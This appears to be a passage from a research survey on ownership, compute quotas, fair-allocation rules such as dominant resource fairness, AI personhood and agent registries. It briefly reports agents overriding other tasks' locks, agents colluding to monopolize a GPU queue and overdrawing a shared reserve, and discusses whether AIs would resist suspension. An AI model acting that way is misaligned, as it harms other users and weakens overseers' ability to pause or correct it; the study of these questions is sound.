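Some of the reasoning probably also applies between AI agents. If A can't keep what it earns from B, it has little reason to trade with B. An agreement not to attack might even work better between two agents than between humans and AIs, because the courts could survive B breaking its promise to A. But the model doesn't determine who owns what when trading starts. It can explain why A and B might respect a division of the cluster into 40 hours, 20 hours and a shared remainder, but not why they should choose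 that division.

It also isn't clear that A and B need rights of their own, since their principals can already own property and sign contracts. If each agent pursues its principal's interests, a contract between the principals gives both agents a reason to comply. Giving agents rights is useful mainly when an agent has goals its principal doesn't share, because it then gains little from its principal's property. Salib and Goldstein have this case in mind, and it is also when people have most reason to worry about letting the agent accumulate wealth.

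### The case against AI personhood, and some replies

*The Rights Monster* (Hoel and Aguirre, 2026) argues against both established routes to legal personhood for AI. People have personhood because of what they are, and companies have it because it is useful. Hoel and Aguirre think the human kind requires a conscious being that persists over time and whose life can go well or badly. They consider current neural networks unlikely to be conscious, and doubt that any consciousness these systems had would be the right sort, partly because advanced AI increasingly works as a swarm rather than as one lasting individual.

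Company-style personhood doesn't require consciousness, so they object to it because of its consequences. They expect almost any right granted to AI to lead to further rights, until people lose power to machines. They cite as an example Delaware's proposal, which would in practice give an AI agent the rights of a corporation. They recommend that natural persons keep control of AI systems, that AIs be registered, and that people be able to read AIs' decisions in court, so that nobody can use an AI to avoid liability.

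How convincing this is depends on whether lawmakers could grant a few rights and stop there. Companies have owned property for centuries without gaining the vote, which suggests lawmakers could. But US courts have extended corporate rights over time, including to political spending, and people have always run companies. Su and Teo (2026), in *Can AI Agents have Rights?*, also separate rights from moral personhood, and present AI rights as a counterweight to companies' power over AI systems. That does little to answer the worry that the AIs themselves would become too powerful.

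Other critics fear that rights would prevent people from turning off a dangerous AI. Alexander and Simon (2026) say in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* that US law already lets the government limit even fundamental rights to protect others, if it follows a fair procedure. They argue that the authorities could therefore suspend an AI in almost every case that matters for safety, provided they saved its weights (the learned numbers that determine its behavior) and its current state so that they could restart it. Permanent deletion would be harder to justify. They also expect an AI with rights to resist less, and compare suspending it to bringing in a cooperative suspect.

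Alexander and Simon discuss the stronger, human kind of personhood, and only for future systems that might merit it. They think company-style rights may be too weak to secure cooperation when an AI's survival is at stake. Their argument is a good reply to the claim that rights and an off-switch can't coexist. It is a weaker reply to Hoel and Aguirre, because an AI could grow rich and influential without ever doing anything that would justify suspending it. The law would also need a rule for who looks after a suspended agent's property, or its rivals would gain by getting it suspended.

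### How much human ownership remains

Human principals still own their property when agents use it. Under a delegation right, for example, the account still belongs to the user. With an AIC, the company would own the assets and an AI would decide how to use them, but the member would still own the company. Under Salib and Goldstein's proposal, however, an AI would own what it earned, and its maker could no longer delete the AI at will.

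If the goal is only for A and B to bargain from 40 and 20 hours, the principals' property is probably enough. The principals can sign a contract that fixes those numbers, and each can instruct its agent to treat them as settled. This requires no view on AI rights and is compatible with all the state laws described above.

### When the principals' own rights are unclear

None of this works well if the principals don't agree on what they own. Suppose they are in different countries, and each country's courts would favor the local party. A's principal expects a court to award it 70 of the cluster's 100 hours, and B's expects to win 60. Together that is 130 hours, so no deal can give both sides as much as they expect to win in court. Each principal also has a reason to sue first in its own country, or to take control of the machines while the case goes on.

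Legal systems may differ on whether an AI can own anything. *Should AIs be people too?* (Brakel, 2026) reports that Argentina's president proposed "non-human corporations" in June 2026. Ohio's bill, however, would void any appointment of an AI to run a company. It is unclear how an Ohio court would treat property held by a Delaware AIC if both states' bills passed.

Delaware's draft addresses part of this problem through consent. An AIC would have to tell anyone it did business with that disputes would go to Delaware's Court of Chancery, and they would accept this by going ahead with the deal. Two AICs that traded with each other would therefore have the same court and, unless their contract specified otherwise, the same law. But if an AIC disrupted the jobs of an agent it had never dealt with, that agent would not have agreed to this, and another state's law might apply.

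Ownership can also be disputed within a single country. Two companies may both claim a dataset, or a developer and its customer may disagree about who owns what an agent produced. A court might take years to decide, but the agents need to know who can use the machine tonight. The principals can agree in advance on a court, a governing law and a provisional division that applies until the court rules. If they share a cluster, the simplest provisional division is usually whatever its operator has allotted to each of them.

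## Compute and other resources allotted by an operator

The operator of a shared cluster can tell agents A and B how much of it each may use. If the operator is neutral and has the right to make the assignment, this gives both agents the same starting point for bargaining. But the allotment has to be specific enough that they can't disagree about what it covers.

### What an allotment has to specify

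Even the amount of compute allotted may be unclear. *Towards Fair Resource Sharing in Agentic LLM Serving* (Lee, Hu et al., 2026) surveys how providers sell access to language models. A dedicated tier gives a customer its own GPUs, a reserved tier guarantees a certain throughput, and a priority tier offers preferential service on shared machines. Standard customers share whatever capacity is available, while flex and batch customers pay less and may wait longer. Only dedicated and reserved customers can fall back on a fixed amount in a negotiation.

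On a shared tier, an agent can still have a right to a proportion of the machine. Lee and colleagues check whether it gets this by comparing the service it was due with the work it completed. Suppose a job would take one hour alone, and four agents share one machine equally. If the job takes four hours, the agent got its quarter, and the job was slower only because the machine was shared. If it takes six, the agent was due 1.5 hours of service but completed only one hour's work, so the ratio is 1.5 and the agent got less than its share. In tests on GPUs, their estimates of how long a job would have taken alone were off by less than 2% on average, so an operator could measure this fairly accurately.

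The time window also matters. If the operator allots B 600 GPU-hours a month instead of 20 a day, B could take all 100 of the cluster's daily hours for six days and leave A with none on those days. Priority determines who waits when both agents want the machine at once. Transferability determines what they can trade. If A can't transfer its hours, it can promise not to use them, but it can't ensure B gets them.

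Unused hours can lapse, accumulate or go to someone else. Under a common scheme called a token bucket, an agent's quota builds up at a steady rate until it reaches a cap. *QoS-Aware Token Scheduling and Private Data Valuation for Multi-Modal Agentic Networks* (2026) applies this to AI agents and notes that each agent's best strategy is to keep using its quota, because a full bucket stops filling. That avoids idle quota but encourages agents to run jobs of little value. The usual way of passing on unused shares is max-min fairness, which Ghodsi, Zaharia and colleagues explain in their talk *Dominant Resource Fairness (DRF)*. If three users have a third of a machine each and one wants only 20%, the other two get 40% each. The operator should make clear that the extra is a loan, or the borrowers may start to count it as theirs.

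Finally, a budget may not reserve any resources for the agent. *Agent libOS* (2026), a system for running agents, distinguishes checking that an operation would fit within the budget from reserving the resources for it. An agent that has only passed the check could lose those resources to another agent before it starts. The system also treats a budget as a limit on work, not as permission to do it.

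Many agent platforms set budgets that only limit the maximum an agent can use. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), for example, describes a test setup that caps each call to a model at 1,500 tokens of output (a token is a word or part of one) and stops work on a question at around 12,000 tokens in total. In *RCR-Router* (2025), a small neural network sets each agent's limit at between 512 and 4,096 tokens a round, depending on its role, the stage of the task and its recent use. These limits control costs, but they don't guarantee an agent the minimum it needs for bargaining if the machine is full.

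### Four ways to divide a resource

Equal shares are simple and require no information about what anyone needs. Because each agent gets a share, an agent can gain by splitting into copies unless the operator allots shares to principals instead. Equal shares also give an agent with hardly any work as much as one with a long queue.

An operator can instead divide the resource by stated need, but this rewards asking for more. A user can gain by overstating its need for just one resource. Ghodsi and colleagues describe a cluster with 100 CPUs and 100 GB of memory, and two users whose tasks each need 1 CPU and 2 GB. The scheduler is designed to keep as much of the hardware busy as possible. If one user claims to need 2 CPUs per task, its tasks appear to use both resources fully, so the scheduler favors them. In a real case, a cloud provider had separate quotas for two kinds of task, map and reduce.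 Users who found the map quota too low ran map tasks in slots meant for reduce tasks.

Past use is harder to fake than a statement of need, but users can inflate it. Ghodsi and colleagues report that a search company offered dedicated machines to users who could keep them busy enough, for example 80% of the time. Users responded by running busy-loops, which occupy a processor without doing anything useful. If an operator announced in advance when it would measure past use, agents would compete to inflate theirs in the same way. Allotting resources by past use also penalizes an agent that finds a more efficient way to do its work, because its record of use is smaller.

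Past use can also count against an agent. Lee and colleagues' scheduler, Duru, gives priority to agents that have so far received less than their share. It reduced load-adjusted 99th-percentile delays by 44% on average, while total throughput stayed between 92% and 127% of the leading existing system's. This compensates agents that were unlucky in the queue without giving any of them a permanent claim.

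An auction rewards willingness to pay, which reflects both how urgent the work is and how much money the principal has. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026), agents running on Gemini Pro bid for a divisible resource, and each got a share equal to its bid divided by the total. When told to maximize their immediate gain, they settled on bids where neither could gain by changing only its own bid. If the whole machine is worth $100 to each of two agents, and half is worth $50, those bids are $25 each. The agents have a reason to collude, because bidding $1 each would split the machine just as evenly. *Efficiency, Feasibility, and Incentive-Awareness in Constrained Online Resource Allocation* (2025) finds that in repeated sales where prices respond quickly to recent demand, agents can also inflate or withhold demand now to change what they pay later.

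### Dominant resource fairness

So far there has been only one resource to divide, but real jobs need several, in different proportions. *Dominant Resource Fairness* (Ghodsi, Zaharia and colleagues, 2011) gives the best-known rule for this case. Its standard example has a pool of 9 CPUs and 18 GB of memory. A needs 1 CPU and 4 GB per task, and B needs 3 CPUs and 1 GB. Both agents can run fractions of a task.

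An equal split gives A and B 4.5 CPUs and 9 GB of memory each. A can then run 2.25 tasks before it runs out of memory, leaving 2.25 CPUs that B could use. B can run 1.5 tasks before it runs out of CPUs, leaving 7.5 GB that A could use.

Under dominant resource fairness (DRF), the operator first identifies each agent's dominant resource, which is the one its tasks use the largest fraction of. A's task takes 1/9 of the CPUs and 2/9 of the memory, so its dominant resource is memory. B's takes 1/3 of the CPUs and 1/18 of the memory, so its dominant resource is CPUs. The operator then runs as many tasks as it can while keeping the agents' shares of their dominant resources equal. If A runs y tasks and B runs z, then 2y/9 = z/3, so y = 1.5z. The CPUs run out when y + 3z = 9, which gives y = 3 and z = 2. A gets 3 CPUs and 12 GB, and B gets 6 CPUs and 2 GB. Each agent gets two thirds of its dominant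 resource and runs a third more tasks than under the equal split.

No agent does worse under DRF than under an equal split. An equal split among n agents lets each use 1/n of its dominant resource. In the worst case, when all the agents have the same dominant resource, DRF still gives each 1/n of it. If their needs differ, they may get more. The equal split therefore works as a disagreement point. An agent cannot improve its position by threatening to leave with its equal share, because it would run no more tasks that way than under DRF.

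But nothing in DRF justifies giving each agent a right to half. Parkes, Procaccia and Shah (2015), in *Beyond Dominant Resource Fairness*, say that this guarantee is appropriate when everyone contributes equally to the pool. They extend DRF so that each agent does at least as well as it would with the resources it put in. An agent that needs a resource it contributed nothing to then has no guaranteed minimum.

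Agreed entitlements don't determine a single division either. *No justified complaints* (2011) starts from each user's entitlement to a percentage of the pool. A user has no justified complaint if it gets at least that percentage of some resource that is fully in use, because giving it more would cut into what others are entitled to. If A and B are each entitled to half, A has a justified complaint about the DRF result, because only the CPUs are fully in use and A has a third of them. If A ran about 4.1 tasks and B about 1.6, both resources would be fully in use and neither agent would have a justified complaint. Both results are based on the same 50–50 entitlements and leave each agent better off than an equal split would.

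A and B would also reach the second result if each started with half of every resource and traded at market prices. However, an agent can gain by lying about its needs under this method. If B claims to need 2 GB per task instead of 1, it gets enough for 1.8 tasks instead of 1.64, and A drops from 4.1 tasks to 3.6. B would gain nothing from the same lie under DRF.

Parkes and colleagues give a short proof that no lie helps an agent under DRF. The simple version assumes that every agent needs some of every resource. If B's lie lowers the common dominant share or leaves it unchanged, B gets no more of its real dominant resource than before, so it can't run more tasks. If the lie raises the common share, every other agent gets more of every resource. That leaves B less of whichever resource was fully used when B told the truth, so B again can't run more tasks.

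The proof assumes that agents need resources in fixed proportions, that they can run fractions of a task, and that the operator divides the pool only once. The assumption about fractions is a serious limitation for AI workloads. Suppose A and B each need to load a 51 GB model on a machine with 100 GB. Only one can run. If the operator picks A, B can claim that its model takes only 50 GB. An equal-split guarantee then entitles B to 50 GB, which leaves too little for A, so the operator gives B the whole machine rather than waste the rest. Parkes and colleagues prove that with indivisible tasks, no rule can at once be efficient, guarantee everyone the value of an equal share, and prevent agents from gaining by lying.

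One option is to keep efficiency and the guarantee, and give up on preventing lies. To set up a bargain between agents, it may be better to give up efficiency at this stage instead. The operator can assign each agent exactly its share without asking what it needs, so the agents have nothing to lie about, and then let them trade.

Sadok, Campista and Costa point out that DRF is fair only while demands stay constant, because it ignores what users received in the past. How much demands vary depends on the agent. *Justitia* (2025) found that one step of a fact-checking agent always took between 360 and 380 tokens of input, whereas Lee and colleagues stress that failures and retries make an agent's remaining work hard to predict. But DRF needs only the ratio between the resources an agent uses, which may be steadier than the total.

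### Ownership and markets inside computers

Mark Miller and Eric Drexler proposed in *Markets and Computation* (1988) that programs could own and trade computing resources. Programmers had already learned to stop one part of a program from altering another part's data, because bugs appeared when several parts changed the same data in unexpected ways. Miller and Drexler saw this separation, called encapsulation, as a reinvention of property rights. But a central scheduler still decided how much processor time and storage each program got.

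Drexler and Miller suggested extending encapsulation to computing resources. The owners of a machine would charge programs for using it, and each program would pass the cost on to whichever program or person it served, perhaps with a markup. A program would give up resources when it could earn more by doing so. Their companion paper, *Incentive Engineering for Computational Resource Management* (1988), describes scheduling processor time by auction and using market negotiation over storage to clear out data that nothing refers to any more.

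Their most useful point for AI agents is that a computer system can make its rules impossible to break, while human law can only punish people who break them. B can't threaten to wipe A's memory if it has no access to that memory. In Xie and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, agents overrode other tasks' locks because they had the privileges to do so.

Miller and Drexler also explain that not everything should be for sale, because negotiation and accounting use resources, and for small enough transactions this overhead outweighs any benefit. They expected programs to form groups somewhat like firms, which would trade with each other but be centrally directed internally. The same probably applies to agents, so A and B might trade blocks of GPU-hours while each assigns time to its own sub-agents. Someone must also own the machines before trading starts, so a market can change who holds entitlements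 but can't supply the first ones.

### Experiments with agents that share a resource

Recent experiments suggest how AI agents behave when none has its own share of a resource. In *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026), Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues had four copies of the same model (GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite or Grok-4.3) manage electricity users with a surplus by day and a shortfall at night. All four agents could draw on a common reserve, which refilled more slowly if they ran it down too far. Each agent had instructions to keep its own supply going, and they couldn't communicate.

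All three models kept the reserve healthy when total demand was no higher than the fastest rate at which it could refill, but overdrew it when demand was 10% or 20% higher. At 20%, the agents' requests over the first 12 rounds averaged between 1.04 and 1.48 times the maximum refill rate, depending on the model, and the reserve fell below its most productive level by rounds 5 to 7. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated that even purely self-interested users would have preserved the reserve if they valued service in the next round at 95% of service now.

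They expect the same problem with shared compute, but the analogy is imperfect because unused GPU-hours can't be saved for later, and heavy use today doesn't shrink the cluster tomorrow. The finding probably applies better to a shared monthly budget, where money that one agent spends early is no longer available to the others.

Voting on a common rule can help agents preserve a shared resource. In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025), Gupta, Zhong and colleagues had agents harvest a shared stock of fish for up to 50 rounds, and agents could give up some of their own resources to punish each other. Groups that also proposed and voted on a rule, without learning from their peers' results, lasted 27.1 rounds on average before the stock collapsed or an agent starved. Groups that could neither vote nor learn from peers lasted 16.2 rounds,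 and those that could learn but not vote lasted 17.6, perhaps because agents copied whoever had recently taken the most. The benefit of voting varied by model, as voting groups running on GPT-4o lasted 16.7 rounds, against 32.3 for the other models. All of these models are now old, so the size of the effect may not carry over to current agents.

*Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested competition for compute. Three agents, A, B and C, queued in that order for one GPU. Each had a job with a 6-hour stage followed by a 4-hour stage. The first 20 hours of GPU time cost $30 an hour and later hours cost $150. Each agent had $180, enough for the first stage at the low price, and earned $500 for finishing it. An agent that had just finished a stage could move one other agent to the front of the queue.

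A used this power in four of six trials, always for C. In some logs it described C as an ally, and in others it said it aimed to unsettle its competitors without giving anything up. When the move was free, A and C tended to alternate until they had used all 20 cheap hours and finished both stages, leaving B unable to finish. When each use cost $80, A and C stopped cooperating sooner and fewer runs ended this way.

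The original queue would have produced a worse outcome than this one, which Huang and colleagues call monopolization. No agent would have finished, because the three first stages would have used 18 of the 20 cheap hours, leaving too few for a 4-hour stage, and no agent could have paid $600 to run one later. The 20 hours were enough for two jobs at most, so someone had to miss out. But B owned no hours that the others had to buy. If each agent had owned a third of the cheap hours and could sell them, two agents could have finished by buying the third agent's share.

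### Quotas that the operator can withdraw

An operator that sets quotas can often change them. If A is negotiating with the operator itself, for example over price, a quota the operator can withdraw at will gives A no protection. A's fallback is then whatever resources it can rent elsewhere.

Such a quota can still work between A and B, as long as neither can affect whether the operator withdraws it. Suppose the operator might close the whole cluster next month for its own reasons. A and B would lose their hours whether or not they had a deal, so they can still start from 40 and 20 hours a day and settle at 60 and 40. But if the operator tends to suspend agents that attract complaints, B can gain threat capacity even without being able to interfere with A's jobs. Suppose B could create a 50% chance that A loses its quota if they don't reach a deal. A's expected fallback then drops from 40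 hours to 20, the same as B's, and they settle at 50 each.

The operator can also discourage trade without meaning to. If A sells ten hours to B, the operator may conclude that A didn't need them and cut A's quota next month. A would then do better to waste the hours than to sell them. To prevent this, the operator could commit to ignoring sales when it sets future quotas.

The operator could also limit withdrawals to a published list of reasons, let an agent keep its hours while the operator investigates a complaint, and give notice of any change. The notice has to cover the period the agents are bargaining over. With 30 days' notice, A and B can safely negotiate next week's schedule from their current quotas. To negotiate a schedule for the next year, they would need the operator to guarantee their quotas for that year.

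## Registering who holds what

An operator could allot 40 GPU-hours a day to agent A and 20 to agent B by sending each a private message. Each agent would then know its own quota but not whether the other knew it, so the quotas wouldn't yet be recognized entitlements. A registry is an official list of who holds what. If both agents must read the same list before using the cluster, A knows that B has seen the quotas, and B knows that A knows this. Neither can plausibly claim later to have understood them differently.

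A registry also ranks competing claims. Suppose A sells ten hours to B and then sells the same ten to a third agent, C. Both buyers have a claim against A, but their contracts don't settle which of them may use the hours. If the first sale registered wins, each buyer can check the registry before paying.

### Filing documents or conferring title

Most US counties keep a public file of deeds. The recorder doesn't decide whether a deed is valid, so a buyer has to trace the chain of past owners, and filing a forged deed doesn't make it valid. England, Australia and New Zealand register title instead, and with few exceptions the person listed as the owner is the legal owner.

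The choice matters most when someone cheats. In New Zealand, Mrs Frazer forged her husband's signature to mortgage their farm. She didn't repay the loan, and the lenders sold the farm to Mr Walker, who knew nothing about the forgery. In *Frazer v Walker* (1967), the Privy Council, then New Zealand's highest court, ruled that Walker owned the farm because the register named him. Under a system of filed deeds, Mr Frazer could have kept his share. Countries that register title usually compensate people who lose land this way.

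Registered title suits bargaining between AI agents better because B can check one entry instead of judging whether A's documents are genuine. It also makes the register a more attractive target, since anyone who can alter an entry gets the hours. For a resource that expires every night, a quick answer about who holds it is probably more useful than a correct one next month, as long as somebody compensates those who lose out when the quick answer is wrong.

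### From application to appeal

Suppose A applies to register its 40 hours. It has to show their source, such as an assignment by the operator, and state the time window, the expiry date and whether it may sell them. The registrar checks that all the entries don't add up to more than the cluster's 100 hours, then publishes the application so that others can object.

If B objects that ten of the hours belong to it, the registrar can enter the undisputed 30 immediately and mark the other ten so that nobody can sell them yet. B should have to pay a deposit, which it loses if the objection is baseless. Otherwise B could block A's entry just to gain leverage.

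A transfer should take effect only when the registrar records it with signatures from both sides. In England, a buyer of land can reserve priority over other claims for 30 working days while completing the purchase. Agents could reserve priority in the same way for a few seconds.

The registrar can fix a typing error alone, but before making a correction that changes who holds something, it must notify the party that would lose and give that party a chance to reply. Appeals should go to someone other than the registrar. The entry normally stays in force during the appeal, so if A wins after the disputed hours have expired, it needs money or later hours as compensation. The registrar should also keep the old entry when it adds a correction, because other agents may have relied on the old entry when making deals.

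### Counting agents that can be copied

A register of owners only works if it's clear who counts as one owner. This is usually clear with people, but an AI agent can copy itself, fork into two versions that go on to do different things, or merge with another agent.

Suppose an operator divides 100 units equally among registered agents. If only A and B are registered, they get 50 each. If A registers a copy of itself, it controls two of the three agents, so it gets about 67 units and B gets 33. With nine copies, A gets about 91. If B registers as many copies as A, they are back to 50 each, with more registrations to maintain.

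A small fee per registration reduces the number of duplicates agents file, but not the total they spend. Suppose A and B divide 100 units in proportion to their registrations, so A gets 100n / (n + m) when it has n and B has m. One more registration is worth roughly 100m / (n + m)² to A, or 25/n when both have n. Each agent stops adding duplicates when this equals the fee, so each pays about 25 units in total, whether the fee is 1 unit (25 registrations each) or 5 units (5 each). If both start with one registration, A's first duplicate gains it about 17 units, so a fee above that would prevent the race to add more. But it would also take about a third of an honest agent's share, unless the first registration were free.

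Counting by principal restores the 50–50 split, but a principal can still get itself counted twice by setting up another company. Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026) summarizes a paper in which Claudio Zucca, of the European Investment Bank, raises the same problem for liability. Owners could create many AI entities at almost no cost and split their activity among them, leaving each with little capital. For example, if a business with 100 units of capital splits into ten companies with 10 each, someone harmed by one of them can collect only 10. Zucca's remedy includes adding up liability across all entities under common control. An operator can likewise count all companies under common control as one principal when allocating shares.

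| Unit that gets an equal share | A's share at the start | After A registers a copy | After A's owner puts the copy in a second company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each registered agent | 50 | 67 | 67 |
| Each company | 50 | 50 | 67 |
| Each group under common control | 50 | 50 | 50 |

The operator can give groups unequal shares, as long as starting another copy of an agent doesn't change a group's share. A hospital with 200 agents, for example, may well need more than a hobbyist with one.

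The simplest rule for forks and merges is that holdings divide when an agent forks and add up when agents merge. If A holds 40 hours and B holds 20, A's successors have 40 hours between them after a fork, and a merger of A and B has 60, so neither step adds hours. Promises have to follow the holdings, or A could fork and leave all its hours with one successor and all its debts with the other.

### The algorithmic corporation

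*How to Count AIs* says an AI has a thin identity when its actions can be traced to a responsible person. A thick identity also requires sorting AI systems into lasting units with coherent goals, so that a penalty reaches the agent whose behavior it is meant to change. The paper illustrates this with identical twins, Anna and Betty. If Anna always gets the blame for what Betty does, and Betty doesn't care about Anna, Betty has no reason to stop. If the twins are happy as long as either of them gets what she wants, one can take the punishment while the other keeps the benefits, so a penalty has to fall on both.

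The paper's solution is the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, which AI systems would run and identifiable people would own. Like Delaware's proposed AI company, it would have its own property and contracts. Whoever held the A-corp's master key, a secret code for signing its decisions, could act for it and issue narrower permissions. For example, one copy of an agent might be allowed to inspect network settings and another to spend up to $100. A national registry would list each A-corp's owners and the public keys for checking its signatures, and could also list what each key permits. A change of owner would take effect only once it was publicly recorded. If A belonged to an A-corp, B could check almost instantly whether A was allowed to sell ten of next month's hours.

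Under this arrangement, the A-corp has 40 hours whether one copy of A uses them or a thousand do. The copies also have a reason to organize themselves. The keyholder is careful about sharing control, because the law would treat anything done with the A-corp's keys as the A-corp's own act. In the paper's example, a copy of Claude told to book a flight to Istanbul might let a copy told to book one to Copenhagen compare car services, but not spend money freely. A-corps that misjudge this lose their resources and fail, so those that survive should tend to act like single agents. That seems plausible for companies that must earn their compute, but less so for one that gets 40 hours every day however badly it is run.

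*How to Count AIs* expects registration and capital costs to discourage owners from setting up a new A-corp for every copy, and points out that AT&T hasn't created millions of subsidiaries to deal with its customers. But AT&T gains little from an extra subsidiary, whereas a second A-corp would be worth 17 units a day under equal shares. A-corps would therefore need a rule like Zucca's, and the registry's list of owners would make it easier to apply.

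The keys create a further risk because a keyholder that gives broad powers to an AI with different goals has no legal remedy if that AI spends everything. New Zealand's rule in Frazer's case is similar, except that it comes with compensation.

The paper proposes eventually making registration compulsory for AI agents that take significant public actions, and requiring businesses to check the agents' credentials. It argues that voluntary registration would probably not be enough, because some businesses prefer not to know whom they are dealing with, and a pedestrian hit by an AI-driven car never chose to deal with it. In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) take a similarly practical view, treating personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that societies can split up to solve particular problems, for example by giving the other party to a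 contract someone to penalize.

### What agent registries record now

The registries that developers built in 2025 and 2026 mostly record who an agent is and how to reach it. *Evolution of AI Agent Registry Solutions* (2025) describes the earliest kind as a file on the agent's website that usually lists the agent's name, address and basic capabilities.

Agent Name Service (ANS) is modeled on the internet's domain name system. The original design, *Agent Name Service (ANS)* (2025), stores an agent's capabilities, security policies, certificates and renewal dates. In the newer version, *Agent Name Service v2 (ANS)* (Courtney, Narajala and colleagues, 2026), a registration authority checks that an applicant controls a domain name, issues certificates, and adds every later change to a log that nobody is supposed to rewrite. The Linux Foundation (2026), which hosts open-source projects, took in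 ANS on November 10, 2026, with support from eleven organizations. The specifications are still drafts. ANS doesn't settle what an agent is entitled to. According to its *Verifiable identity for AI agents*, "Applications still decide what a peer may do."

*ERC-8004*, first drafted by De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis (2025), registers agents on blockchains, which are ledgers that many computers maintain jointly. In the later version, Ethereum's *ERC 8004*, each agent has a token that its owner can sell, and whoever holds the token owns the agent. This registers title only to the agent's identity. The entry can list a wallet for payments, but it doesn't record how much money, compute or data the agent may keep.

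Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, counted 173,473 ERC-8004 registrations on three blockchains up to May 13, 2026. Only 3% of the agents on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base had both a valid registration file and a service to offer. One transaction on Ethereum registered 182 agents at once, and 1% of the wallets there owned 58.5% of the agents. Some platforms register agents and pass them on to users, so these figures don't prove that anyone was cheating. One platform on Base had passed on 6,909 of its 6,975 agents. But an operator that divided 100 units equally among Ethereum's registered agents would have given 58.5 units to that 1% of wallets.

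Official standards work has also concentrated on identity and on helping agents find each other. In June 2026, China issued its first national standard for connecting AI agents, which gives them what Cao calls digital ID cards (*AI agents get ‘digital ID cards’ under China’s first connectivity standard*, 2026). *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards* (Flanagan, 2026) finds less direct duplication than one might expect between the AI work of the main web and internet standards bodies.

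None of these registries appears to record what agents hold. An operator that wants a register of GPU-hours would have to add one, though it could use ANS names to identify the agents in it.

### Reputation as something to lose

ERC-8004 does record an agent's reviews, which are valuable to the agent. The law professor Wulf Kaal argues that an agent with a good record has something to lose and may therefore behave better (paper summarized in Legal Theory Blog's *Kaal on Legal Rights for Intelligent Agents*, 2026). If people preserve the record and whatever the agent needs to resume work, the agent may also do better by accepting a temporary pause than by resisting. An indefinite pause weakens that incentive and can reverse it. A registry could help by freezing a suspended agent's entries so that its rivals can't claim them.

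Kaal warns that these incentives weaken if the agent might lose its record anyway, through a mistake or because someone who benefits destroys it. Suppose the record is worth 100, cheating would gain the agent 30, and an agent that cheats has a 50% chance of being caught and losing the record. The agent would lose 50 on average by cheating, which is more than it would gain, so it doesn't cheat. If there is also a 60% chance that somebody wipes the record whatever the agent does, the record's expected value falls to 40. The agent would then lose only 20 on average by cheating, so it cheats.

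Wiping a record on ERC-8004 would be cheap. Xiong and colleagues put the median cost of manipulating a score at 5.5 cents on Ethereum and less than half a cent on the other two blockchains. The most-reviewed agent had 1,552 reviews averaging 99.9, but a single extreme negative score could bring that average down to zero. They flagged between 59% and 91% of reviewers, depending on the blockchain, as coordinated fake accounts. Users can choose which reviewers to count, but the expected system for rating reviewers doesn't exist yet. Until it does, B could spend a few cents to acquire the means to threaten A's reputation.

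Owners can sell an agent's token, and reviews are tied to the agent's number, so a buyer can also acquire a good record it did not earn. An agent that can replace a ruined record this way has less reason to protect the one it has.

### What happened with domain names

Internet domain names are a useful precedent because early applicants could claim almost anything. Until September 1995, Network Solutions, the company that ran the .com register, gave each name free to the first applicant without checking whether the applicant had any right to it. Dennis Toeppen registered panavision.com that year and asked Panavision, the camera company, for $13,000 to give it up. He had also registered more than 100 other names. A US appeals court ruled against him in 1998.

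Going to court over each disputed domain name was slow and expensive. In 1999, ICANN, which coordinates domain names, adopted a standard dispute procedure that registrants accept as part of their contract. A trademark owner has to show that the name is identical or confusingly similar to the trademark, that the registrant has no legitimate interest in it, and that the registrant registered and used it in bad faith. The panel that hears the case can cancel or transfer the name but can't award damages. A registrant who loses has ten business days to go to court before the transfer takes effect.

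The first case concerned worldwrestlingfederation.com. The registrant had offered to sell it to the wrestling company for $1,000 three days after registering it, and the panel ordered a transfer. The World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), the largest provider of these panels, handled 1,857 cases in 2000 and 6,192 in 2023. It charges $1,500 for a single panelist to decide a dispute over one to five names.

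Later registries tried to prevent disputes with a "sunrise" period, in which trademark owners could apply before anyone else. When .info opened in 2001, its registry accepted applicants' trademark details without checking them, and some applicants invented trademarks. WIPO then processed more than 15,000 challenges. For the new domains that opened from 2013, ICANN set up a central database of verified trademarks. Owners in the database get at least 30 days of priority. For at least 90 days after general registration opens, anyone who applies for a matching name receives a warning.

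For agents, the .info case suggests that a priority period needs checks before it opens, or it rewards whoever is quickest to invent a claim. The dispute procedure is harder to copy. It works partly because every registrant has agreed to it, and an operator could require the same of agents. But a $1,500 case that takes about two months is too slow and expensive for a dispute over ten GPU-hours that expire tonight. An operator would need automatic rulings for small claims and panels only for large or repeated ones. It would also need a cut-off date, or agents would rush to create claims before registration opened.

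### False entries, rival registries and biased registrars

The operator can look for false entries by routinely comparing the register with what the machine does. If the register gives B 20 hours but the scheduler lets it run for only 12, either the entry or the scheduler is wrong. An earlier ANS draft, submitted to the IETF (2026), includes a monitor that compares the live internet with the registration authority's records. Entries that add up to more than 100 hours are also a sign that at least one is false.

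Rival registries can conflict even when each one is internally consistent. In 2001, ICANN launched .biz although a smaller group already ran its own .biz, so the same address could lead to different sites depending on which directory a computer used. ICANN's version prevailed because nearly everyone used its directory. For compute, the registry that the scheduler uses prevails, because no other registry can give anyone hours. Reputation has no equivalent mechanism for choosing between registries. Xiong and colleagues looked at agents registered on more than one blockchain and found no significant correlation between their scores on different chains, so an agent can point to whichever score looks best.

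A registrar that favors one side is harder to detect, because each of its decisions may look reasonable and the evidence is usually in the pattern. The law professor Michael Geist found in 2001 that trademark owners won about 83% of domain-name disputes before a single panelist but 60% before three. The trademark owner chose which organization would hear the case, and that organization usually chose the single panelist, so these organizations had a reason to please trademark owners. This may not fully explain the gap, because registrants with weak cases often didn't respond and so were less likely to ask for three panelists. For a register of compute, one could compare how often each principal's agents win objections and how long their applications take.

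A log that nobody can secretly rewrite helps against backdated entries. But it depends on the key that signs it, and the same ANS draft warns that if someone compromises that key, every record in the log becomes untrustworthy. A dishonest registrar could also show A one version of the log and B another, which the agents can catch by comparing signed copies. Neither check reveals an application that the registrar never entered. Exposing such an omission requires the registrar to give every applicant a signed receipt when the application arrives, and to log refusals as well as entries.

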